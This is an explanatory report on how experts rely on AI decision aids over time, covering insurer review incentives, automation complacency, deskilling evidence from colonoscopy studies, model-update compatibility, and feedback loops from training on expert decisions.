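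However, CMS pays the companies a share of what Medicare saves when they prevent care that doesn't meet its rules. It adjusts the payments for the quality of their work, but a company can still earn more if its clinicians confirm more refusals. A licensed clinician is qualified to disagree with the AI but may not have the time or a reason to do so.

An earlier case shows how little a doctor's sign-off can involve. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had first compared the diagnoses with a list of approved tests and procedures. Cigna disputed the report and said the reviews took place after treatment, so they did not deny anyone care.

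CMS could test its promise for WISeR by comparing how often each company's clinicians reverse refusals that the AI recommends, how long they spend on each one, and how often doctors later get refusals overturned. A low reversal rate could mean that the AI is very accurate, but this would be much less likely if many of the company's refusals were later overturned.

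## How skill and reliance change with long use

An expert who has used an AI for a year may use it quite differently from one using it for the first time, but most experiments are too short to show this. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice published since 2023. In the median trial, each person made 28 decisions. Only 51 trials examined whether the effect of the advice changed with continued use or lasted after the advice stopped.

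At least four things can change over months of use:

- Experts may learn when the AI tends to be wrong.
- They may stop checking its answers.
- They may lose skills they no longer practise.
- The AI or the cases may change.

Several of these can happen at once and cancel out, so steady overall accuracy doesn't mean that nothing has changed.

### Learning where the AI goes wrong

People can learn an AI's weak spots if they find out quickly whether it was right. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested this with a game in which online workers looked for defective objects. The AI was right 80% of the time. A worker who accepted its answer gained 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead get the correct answer but earn nothing. Accepting every answer would also earn nothing on average, so workers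 could make money only by learning when to trust the AI. Its errors followed a pattern (for example, it might always be wrong about blue squares), and workers saw the result after every object. They gradually learned the pattern, more easily when it was simple.

A loan officer has a much harder time learning where a model goes wrong. Suppose an officer decides 1,000 applications a year, 20 of them from seasonal businesses, and the model is wrong about 30% of those 20. The officer encounters about six of these errors a year, mixed in with errors of other kinds. Repayment results may take two years, and there are none for declined applicants. The bank may have replaced the model before the officer can see the pattern.

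An organization can tell experts about an AI tool's known weaknesses instead of waiting for them to discover these themselves. In Knowable Magazine, the radiologist Nina Kottler gives the example of a tool that is wrong on 30% of scans in which the patient moved. However, more than a quarter of the physicians in a 2026 American Medical Association survey said they had received no training about AI.

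### When experts stop checking

If an AI is right 99.5% of the time, an expert who checks 40 of its answers a day will find about one error a week. Almost every check leaves the answer unchanged, so checking can easily start to feel like wasted effort. Researchers call the resulting loss of vigilance automation complacency.

Kottler suggests monitoring how often each radiologist agrees with the AI. If a radiologist accepts 99 out of 100 results from a tool that is 95% accurate on those cases, at least four of the accepted results are wrong. An agreement rate of 95% would be less informative, because the radiologist might have rejected five wrong results or five right ones.

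Reliance can also fall over time, as it did when many British practices stopped using their AI stethoscopes. Experts who keep using a tool may not notice it getting worse, as happened with most of the physicians in the heart sound experiment.

### Separating early effects from later ones

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects that a trial could measure. Suppose a bank has four groups of similar loan officers, and compares them six months after it introduced an AI:

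| Officers | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Have never had the AI | 80% |
| Get the AI for the first time today | 86% |
| Have used the AI for six months and still have it | 83% |
| Have used the AI for six months and lose it today | 77% |

The immediate effect is the gain for new users, which is 6 percentage points. The habituation effect is the difference between long-term and new users, here −3 points. These add up to the global effect, the 3 points the bank gains by giving everyone the AI. The skilling effect compares officers who have just lost the AI with those who never had it. Here it is also −3 points, which would be evidence of deskilling. In a one-week test, the bank would have seen only the 6-point gain.

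A trial that gives some experts the AI throughout and others no AI measures the overall effect, but can't separate its parts. Many other trials, including the bail trial in Dane County, randomize whether the expert sees the AI's advice on each case. Every expert in such a trial sees the advice on some cases, and that experience may affect their unassisted decisions too.

Wang and Baiocchi calculate how misleading this can be. In one of their models, people follow the AI more often the more they have used it, whether it is right or wrong. Over a long trial, the error in the estimated global effect approaches

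−(1 − *p*) × (2μ − 1) × β

Here *p* is the share of cases with advice, μ is the AI's accuracy, and β is how much constant use raises the chance that a person agrees with the AI. If people see advice in half the cases, the AI is 80% accurate and β is 0.2, the trial understates the gain by 6 percentage points. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no sign that advice in one case affected later decisions, but the test may have been too weak to detect such an effect.

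Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring all four effects by randomly assigning experts to always have the AI, never have it, start using it at different times, or stop at different times. This also helps separate habituation from changes in the cases. If officers who start using the AI in month six initially gain less from it than those who started in month one, habituation can't be the reason, because both groups were new to it.

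The design needs many experts. A trial with 12 monthly periods has 24 different schedules, so it needs at least 24 experts, and usually far more for a precise result. The design also assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial. A negative habituation effect could mean that people have started following the AI too readily or that they have started ignoring it, and researchers would need interviews or records of individual decisions to tell which.

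### A fall in detection at four Polish clinics

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. A standard measure of performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI that marks possible growths on the screen. It then switched on automatically on some days and off on others. The researchers compared unassisted colonoscopies from roughly the three months before the AI was introduced with those from roughly the three months after.

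| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, without AI | Afterwards, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| Adenoma detection rate | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

The detection rate without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained significant after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of the AI from the effects of anything else that changed at the same time. In January 2022, Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex, and the endoscopists may have rushed more. The researchers had no record of how long each inspection took. The centre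 with the highest initial rate had the biggest fall, which could also happen if its rate was unusually high by chance in the first three months and returned to normal in the next three.

The detection rate with AI was also below the original 28.4%, though the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. A change in patients or workload could explain the lower rate, but so could a loss of skill that the AI only partly made up for.

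*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that real skill loss is hard to reconcile with the fact that neither adenomas nor advanced adenomas per colonoscopy fell significantly. The first result is weak evidence against skill loss, because the average number of adenomas still fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about 20%, almost the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate. The number of advanced adenomas stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy, which is more reassuring, although there were only about 90 in total.

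Even if the AI caused the fall, the endoscopists may not have lost any skill. They had an average of almost 28 years' experience and were still doing nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, so they are very unlikely to have forgotten in three months what an adenoma looks like. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the endoscopists became less motivated and focused when the AI was off. They cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when they used AI. A lapse of attention might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

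The result could also change how we interpret other trials of this technology. After the AI was introduced, the rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, an apparent benefit of 2.9 percentage points. If using the AI had lowered the unassisted rate, part of that apparent benefit came from a worse comparison group.

### What later colonoscopy studies found

A Norwegian trial tested whether any loss of skill lasts after doctors stop using AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. It measured the share of colonoscopies in which they found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

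| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate after using the AI differed significantly from its rate before, but given the margin of error, the experienced group's rate could have fallen to about 23%. The AI had not helped the experienced endoscopists, so they may never have relied on it much. The inexperienced group took an average of 17 months to get from the first phase to the last, so ordinary learning could have hidden some loss of skill.

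Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish study measured unassisted work while the endoscopists were still using AI on other days. They suggest that any deskilling may disappear after endoscopists stop using AI.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) studied a Japanese centre that had AI in half its examination rooms for three years. Endoscopists' detection of adenomas without AI did not decline. Those who started with a detection rate of at least 25% kept improving, while the others showed no significant change. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on the study, notes that it covered one centre, included no beginners and had developers of the AI on its research team. Over three years, ordinary experience could also have offset a loss of skill caused by using AI.

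These studies are evidence against a lasting loss of skill among experienced endoscopists. The endoscopists may still pay less attention on days without AI, and that may be what the Polish study found.

### Trainees who never acquire the skill

*AI as Teammate* (2026) defines deskilling as the loss of a skill that a person once had, and describes renewed practice as the remedy. Trainees who use AI may never acquire the skill. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, calls this "never-skilling". It is harder to detect than deskilling because a hospital can compare an experienced doctor's unassisted work with their earlier results, but a trainee who has always used AI has no earlier unassisted results.

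AI may also help trainees learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three endoscopists who had trained with AI and three who had trained without it. In their first 1,000 colonoscopies after training, all done without AI, those who had trained with it found adenomas in 35.5% of patients, compared with 30.3% for the others. The AI-trained group also inspected the bowel for about a minute longer, possibly because they had learned to look more carefully after frequent alerts during training. But the researchers did not assign the trainees at random, and with three people in each group, individual differences could easily explain the result.

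*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) describes an experiment with logic puzzles in which people who had asked for AI help did worse once it was no longer available. The help may not have caused the whole difference, because people who found the puzzles harder may have asked for more of it. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* raises a similar problem in medicine, where clinicians are likely to get more support on harder cases.

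The effect of AI on a trainee's skill may depend on the kind of help it gives. Marking a spot on a screen gives the trainee another example to examine, but supplying the solution can replace the thinking the trainee needs to practise. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found that giving users feedback made them less likely to let an AI assistant answer for them. It did not solve the problem of getting them to perform better afterwards than people who had never had the assistance.

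Losing some skills may not matter. In Tanner's *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that surgeons trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Later techniques let them handle many complications without opening it. The comparison works less well when a doctor is supposed to catch the AI's mistakes, because the doctor still needs the skill to recognize them.

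### How a better model can make the pair worse

An expert who has learned where an AI goes wrong may have to relearn this after an update. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a doctor using an AI that predicts which patients will return to hospital. The AI is 95% accurate, and the doctor has learned to trust it for elderly patients. An update raises its accuracy to 98%, but the new model makes errors on elderly patients.

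Suppose 200 of 1,000 patients are elderly. The old model makes errors only on younger patients, whom the doctor checks, while the new model makes errors only on elderly patients.

| | AI's errors | Errors the doctor corrects | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| New model, doctor still checks younger patients | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| New model, doctor checks elderly patients | 20 | 16 | 4 |

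After the update, the AI makes fewer than half as many errors, but the number of wrong final decisions doubles until the doctor changes which patients they check.

Bansal and colleagues updated the AI halfway through the game with defective objects, raising its accuracy from 80% to 85%. Workers did better after the update if it introduced no new kinds of error. Otherwise, they did worse than they would have with the old AI, because they had to learn a new pattern of errors.

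Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right. In the hospital example, this is 930 out of 950, or 98%. Even when the score is high, the new errors can be a serious problem if they fall where the expert has stopped checking, so a hospital should also calculate the score separately for the cases its doctors trust the AI to handle.

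Developers can make an update more compatible by training the new model with an added penalty for errors the old model didn't make. In the researchers' tests on data about reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, some increase in compatibility reduced accuracy only slightly, but a large increase could reduce it more. Training the new model to match the old one's outputs worked less well, because it also rewarded repeating the old model's mistakes.

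### How experts' errors can return through the model

A similar problem arises when developers train a model on experts' past decisions. Suppose loan officers wrongly decline 60 out of every 100 sound applicants from a new kind of business. If a model trained to predict the officers' decisions cannot distinguish between these applicants, it will recommend declining all 100. If the officers follow it for half of the 40 applicants they would have approved, they will decline 80.

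If the bank then trains its next model on these decisions, that model will learn the same mistake with more confidence. When the bank compares the model's predictions with its officers' decisions, they will match 80% of the time, up from 60%, which looks like an improvement.

Training the model to predict repayment avoids copying the officers' decisions directly. But as the officers decline more of these applicants, the bank will have less evidence of whether they repay, unless it still lends to a few chosen at random.

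### The evidence for possible remedies

Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter also titled *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, propose scheduling periods of work or simulation without AI, and auditing performance with and without it separately. These proposals are reasonable, but the Polish endoscopists already worked without AI on many days and their detection rate still fell, so alternating between the two may not be enough to keep experts attentive. The case for unassisted practice is stronger for trainees, who have not yet learned the skill.

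Audits also need many cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4%, a clinic would need roughly 820 unassisted colonoscopies before the change and another 820 after it. The Polish endoscopists each averaged 42 before and 34 after. A clinic could therefore monitor its endoscopists as a group, but detecting a similar fall in one person's performance would take much longer.

Planting known errors among the AI's predictions tests whether experts are checking them and gives the experts immediate feedback. If the AI is normally wrong in 1 case in 200, planting one error in every 100 cases triples the number of errors they see. A hospital could test whether this also makes experts more careful with real cases by planting errors for only some of them. It would need to reveal each planted error before anyone acted on it.

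People can learn an AI's weaknesses from quick, clear results, as the workers did in Bansal and colleagues' game. But the physicians who were shown a worthless classification of patients still believed it after seeing dozens of individual outcomes. A review of outcomes is therefore likely to be more useful if it groups them, for example by showing how often the AI was right about seasonal businesses and how often officers were right to override it.

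Bansal and colleagues' experiment provides good evidence that model updates can disrupt people's work, but it did not compare ways of warning them. If a hospital tells its doctors only that a model's accuracy has risen from 95% to 98%, that could encourage them to check its predictions less. Before switching, the hospital could run both models on the same past cases and tell its doctors which kinds of patient the new model gets wrong more often than the old one.
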